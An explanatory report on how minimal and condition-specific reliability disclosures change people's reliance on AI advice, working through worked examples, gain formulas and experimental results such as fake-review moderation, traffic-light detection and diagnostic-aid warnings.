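# How detailed and minimal reliability information change people's reliance on AI

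## Reliability disclosures and reliance: the basic terms

A reliability disclosure is any information given to users about how often, or when, an AI system is wrong. It can be as short as a one-line warning under a chat window about possible mistakes, or as long as a table of accuracy figures for different kinds of cases. It matters because users often decide whether to follow the AI's recommendation.

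A moderator at a travel website might sort hotel reviews into real ones, written by people who stayed at the hotel, and fake ones. An AI labels every review. It is right about 90% of the time but does badly on reviews of fewer than 50 words. One of the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) used a task of this kind.

With no disclosure, the moderator sees only the labels. With a general warning, the moderator reads only that the AI can make mistakes. An overall accuracy figure is a single number for all cases together, such as "The AI is right on 90% of reviews." A condition-specific disclosure identifies one or more failure conditions, which are describable kinds of case on which the AI is markedly less accurate than usual. For example, the moderator might read, "The AI is right on only 40% of reviews under 50 words."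 Case-level confidence is given separately for each output, so the AI might mark one review as fake with 95% confidence and the next as fake with 60%.

Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why a developer who knows about the problem with short reviews might not simply fix the AI. Engineers cannot repair a neural network by correcting a faulty line of code, practitioners report that fixing one failure can cause others elsewhere, and training data for unusual cases may be expensive or hard to find. A disclosure lets people work with the imperfect system in the meantime.

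### Two meanings of "detailed"

People who call a disclosure detailed may mean that it contains a lot of information or that it helps readers tell the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A disclosure can do either without doing the other.

Suppose the moderator reads a full page about the AI and learns that its developers trained it on reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them real, and that its accuracy ranged from 89% to 91% across four tests. The moderator now knows much more about the AI but still has no reason to treat one review differently from another. The single sentence about reviews under 50 words gives the moderator a reason to treat those reviews differently from the rest.

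Reporting an AI's accuracy under different conditions doesn't always help people decide when to rely on it. For example, a developer could list the AI's accuracy for each day of the week on which guests posted their reviews, but the list wouldn't help if the AI does equally well every day. A useful breakdown can also be based on the AI's outputs instead of its inputs. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who knows that an AI almost never errs when it gives a positive answer. That person can accept the positive answers and scrutinize only the negative ones.

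Case-level confidence gives every output its own figure, so it may distinguish between outputs better than any other disclosure. The figures are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that about 80% of outputs marked 80% are correct. But an AI that is right 90% of the time and marks every output "90%" is also calibrated, and its figures don't help people choose which outputs to check.

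*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, makes a related distinction. "Calibration" is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. "Resolution" is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in the system's performance barely change the person's trust. "Specificity" is how far trust attaches to a particular function or to the present situation, rather than to the system as a whole. In these terms, an overall accuracy figure can bring the moderator's trust to about the right level on average, but it doesn't improve resolution.

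### Reliance, trust and mental models

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's output, whether they follow it, check it, override it, or delegate the task to the AI. Some automation researchers use the word more narrowly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, uses "reliance" only for letting the automation act without interfering, and "compliance" for accepting a recommendation or an alert. Under these narrower definitions, a moderator who accepts an AI's label is complying, although the broader definition counts this as reliance.

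Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust, as a willingness to be vulnerable, from acting on the advice.

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Factors such as workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own judgement also affect whether they rely on an AI. A moderator who distrusts the AI may still accept its labels at the end of a long shift because checking takes effort. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*,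 cite a meta-analysis in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. Trust ratings are therefore at best a weak proxy for how a disclosure affects reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also warn that trust measures do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

If a disclosure works, it does so by changing the person's mental model, their working idea of how the AI behaves and when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, focus on what they call the AI's error boundary. A person who knows when the AI errs can decide when to accept its recommendation and when to override it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the simplest such model as a function that assigns every possible input either "trust" or "do not trust". Nobody has a complete function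 like this, because people build their models from limited experience, and the moderator may never find out which of yesterday's labels were wrong. A condition-specific disclosure supplies part of the model that people would otherwise have to learn from experience.

### Appropriate reliance and the sorting of cases

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A disclosure needs to do more than reduce reliance where over-reliance is common and increase it where under-reliance is common, as a hypothetical batch of 100 reviews shows.

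Ten of the 100 reviews are short. The AI is right on 4 of these and on 86 of the 90 longer ones, for a total of 90. The moderator's unaided accuracy, meaning how often the moderator is right without the AI, is 70%. The moderator and the AI agree on 60 reviews and are right on all of them. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 28 of the 32 longer reviews and the moderator is right on 6 of the 8 short ones.

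| What the moderator does on the 40 disagreements | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Rejects the AI when it is right | Reviews right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own answer every time | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Follows the AI every time | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides the AI on 8 reviews picked at random (average result) | 8 | 6 | 86 |
| Overrides the AI on the 8 short reviews | 4 | 2 | 94 |

In both of the last two rows, the moderator relies on the AI in 32 of 40 disagreements, but the results differ by eight reviews. A warning that made the moderator more sceptical of all labels equally would lead to something like the third row, which is worse than following the AI blindly. Scepticism improves the results only when the moderator applies it to the short reviews.

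Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this point a formal shape. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI, given that the AI and the person disagree:

γ = Pr[final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer]

They then compare the person's results with the best a perfectly rational decision-maker could do with the same information, and divide the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. If length is the only clue, the best attainable result in the invented batch is 94. The moderator who always follows the AI falls 4 reviews short, all of it reliance loss. The moderator who overrides at random follows the AI at the ideal rate, 80%, but falls 8 short, all of it discrimination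 loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that an accuracy figure may help people who misjudge how often the AI is right, but such a figure cannot show the second moderator which eight reviews to override.

Even the bottom row contains four instances of over-reliance and two of under-reliance, although the moderator makes the best possible use of knowing the length. Fok and Weld address this by distinguishing two standards. Following the AI was appropriate under the outcome-graded standard if the AI turned out to be right, and under the strategy-graded standard if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They argue for the strategy-graded standard. Two loan applications could be identical in every recorded detail and receive the same advice from the AI, yet one borrower defaults and the other repays. Under the outcome-graded standard, the same decision would then be appropriate in one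 case and inappropriate in the other.

Their argument is persuasive for disclosures in particular, because a disclosure can only inform people's expectations of the AI. Appropriate reliance therefore means following the AI where it is more likely than the person to be right, and overriding it where it is not. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who leave a camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to err. Over-reliance and under-reliance are still useful as counts of errors, but even a good disclosure cannot be expected to bring them to zero.

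Whether a person should rely on an AI depends partly on how well they would do without it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classifies AI advice by whether it is better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. Even if short reviews are a failure condition for the AI, a moderator who does worse than the AI on them should still follow its advice there.

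### From automated controllers to chatbots

These ideas are older than current AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologists Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators' trust in automatic controllers changed with the controllers' faults. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field the terms "misuse", for over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", for neglecting it, which they traced largely to false alarms. Researchers still use both terms. Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe a case of disuse, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

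Their advice to designers was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Their more specific recommendations included showing the automation's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation. Both are close precursors of the disclosures in the hotel example. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that they gave examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance, and later definitions vary. Raees and Papangelis still call the constructs fragmented.

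Chatbots make it harder to judge when to rely on AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, that a question may have no agreed correct answer, and that a system that attempts any task can seem competent at all of them. Unlike the moderator, who faces two labels and one known weak spot, the user of a general assistant faces an open-ended range of tasks on which the assistant's ability may vary.

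### What detail might do to reliance

There are three plausible accounts of what happens when the moderator learns about the short reviews, and they lead to different predictions.

The hopeful account, which Cabrera and colleagues set out to test, is that people who know where an AI systematically fails will override it there and do better overall. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 reviews but on only 4 of the 10 short ones, it must be right on about 96% of the longer ones. A moderator who works this out should rely less on the AI's labels for short reviews and, if anything, more on its labels for longer ones.

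A second possibility is overload. People have to read, remember and apply each extra condition while doing their work, and those who see the same alerts repeatedly may begin to ignore them. Because of this concern, Cabrera and colleagues limited their descriptions to short ones that people can act on and that cover common or serious failures. If overload dominates, the moderator's decisions will stay about the same or get somewhat worse, and adding more conditions will worsen them further. This account and the hopeful one could both be right at different lengths of disclosure, since one condition might help where ten would not.

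On the third account, any mention of failure lowers reliance everywhere. The moderator reads that the AI does poorly on short reviews, concludes that it is not very good, and starts overriding it on long ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, which would make a weakness in one look like evidence of weakness in others. Lee and See add that people who begin by expecting perfect automation may abandon it once they find a flaw. But their notion of specificity gives a reason to doubt this account, since trust can also be limited to one function, and people can plan around a fault they can predict.

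Overall reliance may drop if either the first or the third account is true, so it is not enough to tell these accounts apart. Reliance on the AI for longer reviews is more informative, because the AI is nearly always right about them and a moderator who is sorting keeps following it, while one who has lost faith in it does not.

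## Working out which failure conditions are worth naming

A developer who tests an AI closely will usually find more failure conditions than users can remember, and naming some of them would make users' decisions worse. A failure condition is worth naming if people make better decisions once they know about it. Simple arithmetic shows when that can happen.

### When naming a condition helps

Let p be the share of cases that meet the condition. In those cases, the AI is right with probability a₁ and the person, unaided, with probability h₁. In all other cases, these probabilities are a₀ and h₀.

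Suppose that people who haven't heard of the condition always follow the AI. Their accuracy is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. If they learn about the condition, use their own answers inside it and keep following the AI everywhere else, their accuracy becomes p·h₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. The difference is:

gain = p(h₁ − a₁)

The gain depends on whether the person is more accurate than the AI inside the condition. How far the AI's accuracy drops from its level outside the condition doesn't matter, because the outside accuracy cancels out. For the short hotel reviews, the moderator was right 80% of the time and the AI 40%, so the gain is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 4 reviews in 100, which is the rise from 90 to 94 in the earlier table.

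Now suppose a condition covers a quarter of all cases. The AI is right on 95% of cases outside it and 35% of cases inside it, and the person is right on 70% of both. Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy, and overriding it only inside the condition gives 88.75%. A second AI has the same overall accuracy of 80%, but it is equally accurate inside and outside the condition. Overriding this AI inside the condition lowers accuracy to 77.5%, because the person's answers, which are right 70% of the time, replace answers that are right 80% of the time.

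Naming a genuine failure condition can also lower accuracy. If the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% under that condition but the person's is only 50%, overriding the AI on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points when they make up a quarter of the total.

When a task has only two possible answers, people can also do the opposite of what the AI recommends. Reversing an AI that is right 35% of the time gives 65% accuracy, which is still slightly worse than the person's own 70%. Reversing one that is right 20% of the time gives 80%, so even someone with no skill at the task could benefit. People don't necessarily realize this. In Cabrera and colleagues' fake-review task, the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, but telling participants so did not significantly raise their accuracy on those reviews. The researchers suspected that participants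 didn't know whether to override an AI that was probably wrong.

The formula counts every error equally. Naming a condition that covers 2% of cases, where the person beats the AI by 50 points, therefore yields the same one-point overall gain as naming one that covers 20% of cases, where the person beats it by 5 points. If errors in the rarer condition are ten times as harmful, that condition should be named first.

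Few people follow an AI every time, so a more general version is useful. Let u₁ and u₀ be the shares of cases that people override inside and outside the condition before they learn about it, and v₁ and v₀ the shares afterwards:

gain = p(v₁ − u₁)(h₁ − a₁) + (1 − p)(u₀ − v₀)(a₀ − h₀)

The first term is smaller if people have already noticed the problem and override the AI there. The second is positive if people who know where the AI is weak stop overriding it elsewhere. Suppose people in the 95%/35% example had been overriding a random fifth of all cases, which gave them an accuracy of 78%. If naming the condition led them to override every case inside it and none outside, their accuracy would rise by 10.75 points instead of 8.75. Both versions of the formula assume that people choose at random which cases to override within each group. People who override mainly when they are sure of their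 own answer may do better than the formula predicts.

### Conditions people can recognise

So far the person has recognised the condition every time. In practice people will miss it on some cases and imagine it on others. Let r be the chance that someone spots the condition when it is present, and f the chance that they see it where it is absent. For people who would otherwise always follow the AI:

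gain = p·r(h₁ − a₁) − (1 − p)·f(a₀ − h₀)

The second term is the cost of overriding the AI on cases it handles well. The table applies this to the same example.

| What the person does | Accuracy inside the condition | Accuracy outside it | Overall accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 35% | 95% | 80% | 0 |
| Recognises the condition perfectly (r = 1, f = 0) | 70% | 95% | 88.75% | +8.75 |
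| Sometimes mistakes other cases for it (r = 0.8, f = 0.2) | 63% | 90% | 83.25% | +3.25 |
| Often mistakes other cases for it (r = 0.8, f = 0.4) | 63% | 85% | 79.5% | −0.5 |

In the last row, the person would have done better without being told about the condition, even though the condition is real and the person is twice as accurate as the AI when it applies.

Rare conditions leave less room for error, because there are more other cases to confuse with them. If the condition covered 5% of cases instead of 25%, then to break even, someone who spotted it 80% of the time would have to mistake fewer than 6% of the other cases for it. In the original example, they could mistake up to 37%.

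People often override correct AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of AI advice affects reliance, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They were not responding to a named failure condition, so these figures do not measure f.

People can act on a failure condition only if they can recognise it before they know the answer. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people to decide, with an AI's help, whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. They gave participants a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. The lowest figure was 62%, for images with one to four traffic lights. Nobody could act on that figure, because anyone who knows that an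 image contains one to four traffic lights already knows the answer.

The card could have described the same weakness in terms of the AI's answers, which participants could see. The AI was right on 78% of all images and 86% of those without a traffic light. About half the images had no light, so the AI must have been right on about 70% of the others. It was therefore right about 83% of the time when it reported a light and about 74% of the time when it reported none. Anyone can recognise a "no light" answer, but it may not be worth overriding, since the card put people's average accuracy at 72%.

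Users and the AI may also have different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient doesn't take their medication when the AI's records don't include this. Sometimes the AI has information that the user lacks, and two cases that differ for the AI can then look the same to the user. If an AI fails at certain values of a variable that users never see, the failure is worth fixing, but it isn't worth describing to users in terms of that variable.

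Software can sometimes recognise the affected cases for the user. Cabrera and colleagues showed their warning on every affected case and no others, which in effect set r to 1 and f to 0. Their participants therefore worked under better conditions than someone who reads a list of weaknesses once and has to apply it from memory.

Recognising a failure condition early enough may let people avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work in an explainable-AI research programme, describes a combat game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI players. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this used their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Doing so turns a case the AI handles badly into one it handles well. If people could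 do this for every affected case in the running example, accuracy would reach 95%, compared with 88.75% if they overrode the AI.

### Simple and predictable error boundaries

The best-known evidence on which failures people can learn comes from a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting earns money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

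The researchers made the rule for defects random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. Workers could earn money only by using the feedback after each decision to work out when the AI, Marvin, failed. Each version of the game had 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", marked Marvin's errors than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Their scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations to rule out.

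One worker's record illustrates this kind of learning. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on several small blue ones. She added those to her rule, made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

The researchers then made Marvin's errors less predictable. In three versions, Marvin failed only on objects that matched the description, and it failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of them. The share of workers who chose correctly rose towards 100% over time in all three, although the added randomness made it harder for them to trust Marvin. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of matching objects and 15% of all others. The share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%, although a worker who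 knew the rule could have chosen correctly about 85% of the time.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin never failed outside the condition, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents. With a 15% failure rate, accepting it earned only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to learn the rule. But the result also fits the formula, because scattered errors outside the condition lower a₀, making the contrast that makes the condition worth knowing smaller and harder to see.

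These workers had to discover the condition themselves, but a disclosure would have told them. Disclosure is most valuable where people get no feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Users who get no feedback won't find even a simple failure condition by themselves.

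### Finding candidate conditions

The most direct method is to take test cases with known answers, sort them into groups and compute the AI's accuracy in each. The groups can come from existing labels, such as the subject of an exam question, or from earlier evidence about similar systems. Cabrera and colleagues chose the two groups of reviews where their AI was weak based on research on common failures of language models.

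Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which groups to tell people about. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The condition in the running example has a coverage of 81% and an error ratio of about 1.9. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They add that a lower ratio might be enough in a field like medical diagnosis.

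They applied this threshold to older language models on two sets of questions. One was MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled by the skill it tests. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills there, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned that one weakness and handled it perfectly would still have no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

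The other set was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. All its maths subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5. If a disclosure named them all, someone working on maths problems would learn only that GPT-3.5 is often wrong at maths, which would not help them choose between one problem and another.

Coverage and the error ratio are good for finding candidate conditions, but neither measures how well people do on the same cases. A developer who ranks conditions by these two measures alone may give the top rank to a condition in which users do even worse than the AI.

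If no suitable labels exist, developers can search automatically for groups of cases where the AI often fails. Some tools convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and look for clusters where errors are frequent. Others train a decision tree to predict the AI's errors, so that each branch can be read as a condition. Clusters come without names, so someone has to work out what the cases in each one have in common and describe it in words that users will understand.

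### Learning rules from errors

Mozannar and colleagues automated the whole process in a method called IntegrAI, which looks for places where people's reliance on the AI should change. It works as follows:

1. For each test case, the developer records the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer of a person working alone, and whether people who saw the AI's answer relied on it. In the traffic-light study, 25 participants provided data on 400 images, and prediction models trained on those images filled in the rest.
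2. A separate model converts every case into an embedding.
3. An algorithm searches for a region, made up of all the cases within some distance of a central point, and attaches one instruction to it: use the AI or ignore it. It picks the region where following the instruction would most improve on what people already do.
4. Each region has to meet certain limits. In one test it had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same instruction had to be best for at least 80% of them.
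5. The algorithm adds the region to its list, recalculates the possible gains and searches again. Cases outside every region keep people's existing habits.
6. A language model reads 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description that separates them.
7. The algorithm finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. It gives both to the language model, asks for a better description, and repeats the process.

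The last two steps can considerably change the wording. For a region of night-time highway images without cars, the first description didn't mention that there were no cars, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway at night. In another test, the method described a set of apple photos as "fruit" when it had no outside examples and as "apple" when it had them.

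Finding the right regions was harder. Mozannar and colleagues planted known strong and weak regions in simulated data and measured how well several methods recovered them, using the adjusted Rand index, on which random grouping scores 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the road images, 0.17 on MMLU questions and 0.07 on everyday photos. The three rival methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11. Developers should therefore treat the regions these methods find as suggestions to check.

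The researchers then taught the regions to people. All participants saw the card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several subgroups. Some also had a lesson on each region. They tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the region's description, the recommended action and both accuracy figures. They could also look through more examples. Another group had no lessons but saw the recommendations next to the AI's answers during the task.

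| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who took the lessons did better than either the AI or people working alone. Compared with the group that had AI but no lessons, the only other significant difference on either task was the much lower accuracy of people who answered MMLU questions alone.

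The descriptions probably did not cause the traffic-light gain. One region covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly any road image, and most of the others were about as vague. A comparison group practised on examples from another method's regions, with feedback but without descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between that group and the one with full lessons could be due to chance, so practice with feedback may explain much of the gain.

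The MMLU descriptions were clearer, with regions such as marketing, anatomy and logical fallacies, but teaching them had no effect. The gain formula suggests why. On the participants' card, the AI's worst three of the study's 14 subjects were global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios, with accuracies of 42% to 44%. If people were right on those subjects as often as they were overall, they would beat the AI by about 10 points. Always overriding the AI on those three subjects would then raise overall accuracy by only about 2 points, too little for a study of this size to detect. The lessons could add even less, because everyone had seen the card.

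Mozannar and colleagues also point to the large gap between the AI and the participants, and to explanations in which the AI had already expressed doubt about its answer. Stringham and colleagues suspect poor descriptions instead. They tested whether several methods could rediscover known weaknesses, and had another AI grade how well the descriptions matched. On GPT-3.5's weak maths subjects in MMLU, showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking for common features scored 4.47, while IntegrAI scored 2.40. On GPT-4o's one weak skill in MathCAMPS, both scored 3.00. Poor descriptions could well spoil other disclosures, but in the original experiment even good ones probably couldn't have helped much.

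### Profiling the weaknesses of language models

A general-purpose language model can do so many tasks that a developer can't list all the relevant groups in advance. Newer methods build the groups from the test questions or from the failures.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write down the skill that each test question requires, then repeatedly clusters similar skills to form a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down. At each point in the tree, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The method reports a skill as weak only if all its sufficiently large subdivisions are weak too. If a model does badly at abstract algebra but well at basic arithmetic operations, the method searches below "algebra" for the specific weakness. On a maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini was right on 75.1% of questions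 about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships, and a user can recognise both kinds of question.

The tree also identified a false weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a group of sensitive topics. Zeng and colleagues found many toxic requests in that group, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over ones that refused. Before naming a condition, a developer should read some of the supposed errors to check that they are errors.

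EvalTree can find only the weaknesses that its test questions reveal. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions. It alternates between unfamiliar topics and small variations on questions that the model got wrong, and it uses web searches and code to help establish the correct answers. It then groups the failures by kind of error, and compares them with similar questions that the model answered correctly to find where each weakness ends. In one comparison, it found 10 to 19 clusters of failures in each of four models, while existing benchmarks revealed 2 to 6.

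Across 12 models, the error rates on these generated questions ranged from 31% to 90%. These rates do not belong in a disclosure because the search is designed to move towards questions that the model gets wrong, so they overstate how often users will see errors. To estimate p and a₁, a developer needs a separate sample of the cases that users bring to the AI.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models pass and which fail them. Given one task that a new model failed and one that it passed, the method used patterns from the other models to rank the failed task as riskier 88% of the time. This could give developers an early idea of where a new model is likely to fail. But tasks that the same models fail may not look alike to a user, so a group that predicts failure well may still be a poor condition to name. Saban also found that, in tests of attacks on AI agents,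 the success rate according to an AI judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the actual rate when the attacks were run. Developers who use an AI to mark test answers should check a sample of its marks.

All three methods measure how well models perform, but not how well people do on the same tasks. They can suggest failure conditions, but the developer still has to find out whether users would do better than the model under those conditions. A list made this way also goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

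### Small samples and chance subgroups

An accuracy figure from a small group is imprecise. If the AI is right on 12 of 20 short reviews, its measured accuracy is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If it is right on 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. The larger sample supports overriding the AI if the moderator is right 70% of the time, but the smaller sample is too imprecise to show which of them is more accurate.

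Searching through many groups makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI is 80% accurate on every kind of case, and a developer divides 800 test cases into 40 groups of 20. There is a 73% chance that at least one group will show accuracy of 60% or lower through luck alone. If the developer names that group as a failure condition, users will override an AI that is better than they are, as in the losing version of the earlier example.

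The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. With 40 groups, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 40, or about 0.001. Researchers in this field often skip this step. Mozannar and colleagues tested subgroups for their card without a correction and acknowledge that many of the results might not remain significant with one. Zeng and colleagues do not correct the tests in their tree either, and suggest compensating through the choice of accuracy threshold.

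A more direct check is for the developer to look for weak groups in one half of the test cases and measure their accuracy in the other half. In the example with 40 groups, the unlucky group would average 80% on the new cases, and the developer would drop it from the list. A real weakness will usually look milder in the second half, because the search favours groups that also had some bad luck. The accuracy from the second half is the one to publish. Zeng and colleagues split their data this way, and the weaknesses they found generally appeared again on the new questions.

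Statistical significance doesn't make a condition worth naming either. The traffic-light card listed the AI's accuracy as 75% on images taken in daytime or overcast weather and 76% on those with few pedestrians, compared with 78% overall. With thousands of images, differences of two or three percentage points can be statistically significant, but participants could do little with them.

A rare condition that covers 2% of cases will appear only about 20 times in a random sample of 1,000. The developer can estimate p from that sample but needs more cases of the same kind to measure accuracy. People have to answer some of these cases without the AI, because the decision depends on the gap between h₁ and a₁. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, the developer needs roughly 175 answers from each to show with reasonable confidence that people are better. A gap of 35 points, as in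 the running example, would be clear with fewer than 20 from each.

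## Giving only a general warning or an overall accuracy figure

A general warning and an overall accuracy figure apply equally to every output, so neither can show the hotel moderator which labels to doubt. Either can still raise or lower reliance across all cases and help people choose between systems.

How people should use an overall accuracy figure depends on how good they are at the task. The moderator, who labels 70% of reviews correctly without help, should follow every label from an AI that is right on 90% and ignore an AI that is right on 60%. If both AIs were available, the moderator could use the two figures to choose between them.

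People are also surer of some answers than of others, and an overall accuracy figure can help them decide when to trust their own. Suppose a task has two possible answers. On a given case, the person is right with probability c and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are a(1 − c) to c(1 − a), so the AI is more likely to be right whenever a is greater than c. Someone who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time should therefore override it only when they are more than 90% sure of their own answer. A general warning doesn't give people this threshold, and the threshold is useful only to those who judge their own certainty well.

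### Warnings about a biased diagnostic aid

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in three experiments. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. That colour made up between 60% and 80% of the cells.

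An AI gave a recommendation on each of the first 60 samples. Its advice was wrong on all ten samples of one kind and right on the other 50. The ten were the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones in the first experiment, and those with 60% dark cells in the other two. The researchers then switched the AI off for another 25 samples to see whether people would keep making its mistake.

The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

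| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

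In the first experiment, with 175 university students, error rates differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.024), but the wording accounted for only about 4% of the variation (partial eta squared = 0.043). The only significant difference between any two groups was in the second half of the assisted trials, when people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who had read neither figure (p = 0.022). The group that had read neither figure followed the wrong advice more often as the task went on, while the other two groups stayed about the same.

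In the second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. This warning cut errors on the affected samples by almost half, and the benefit lasted after the AI was turned off (p = 0.005, partial eta squared 0.039).

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made about eight times as many errors on the affected samples as the group without it, which is why the effect of group was much larger (partial eta squared 0.145).

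Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than the group that had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the drop from 24% to 15% may be real or may be due to chance. A warning nearly halved errors in one experiment and barely changed them in a close repeat, so developers can't depend on it.

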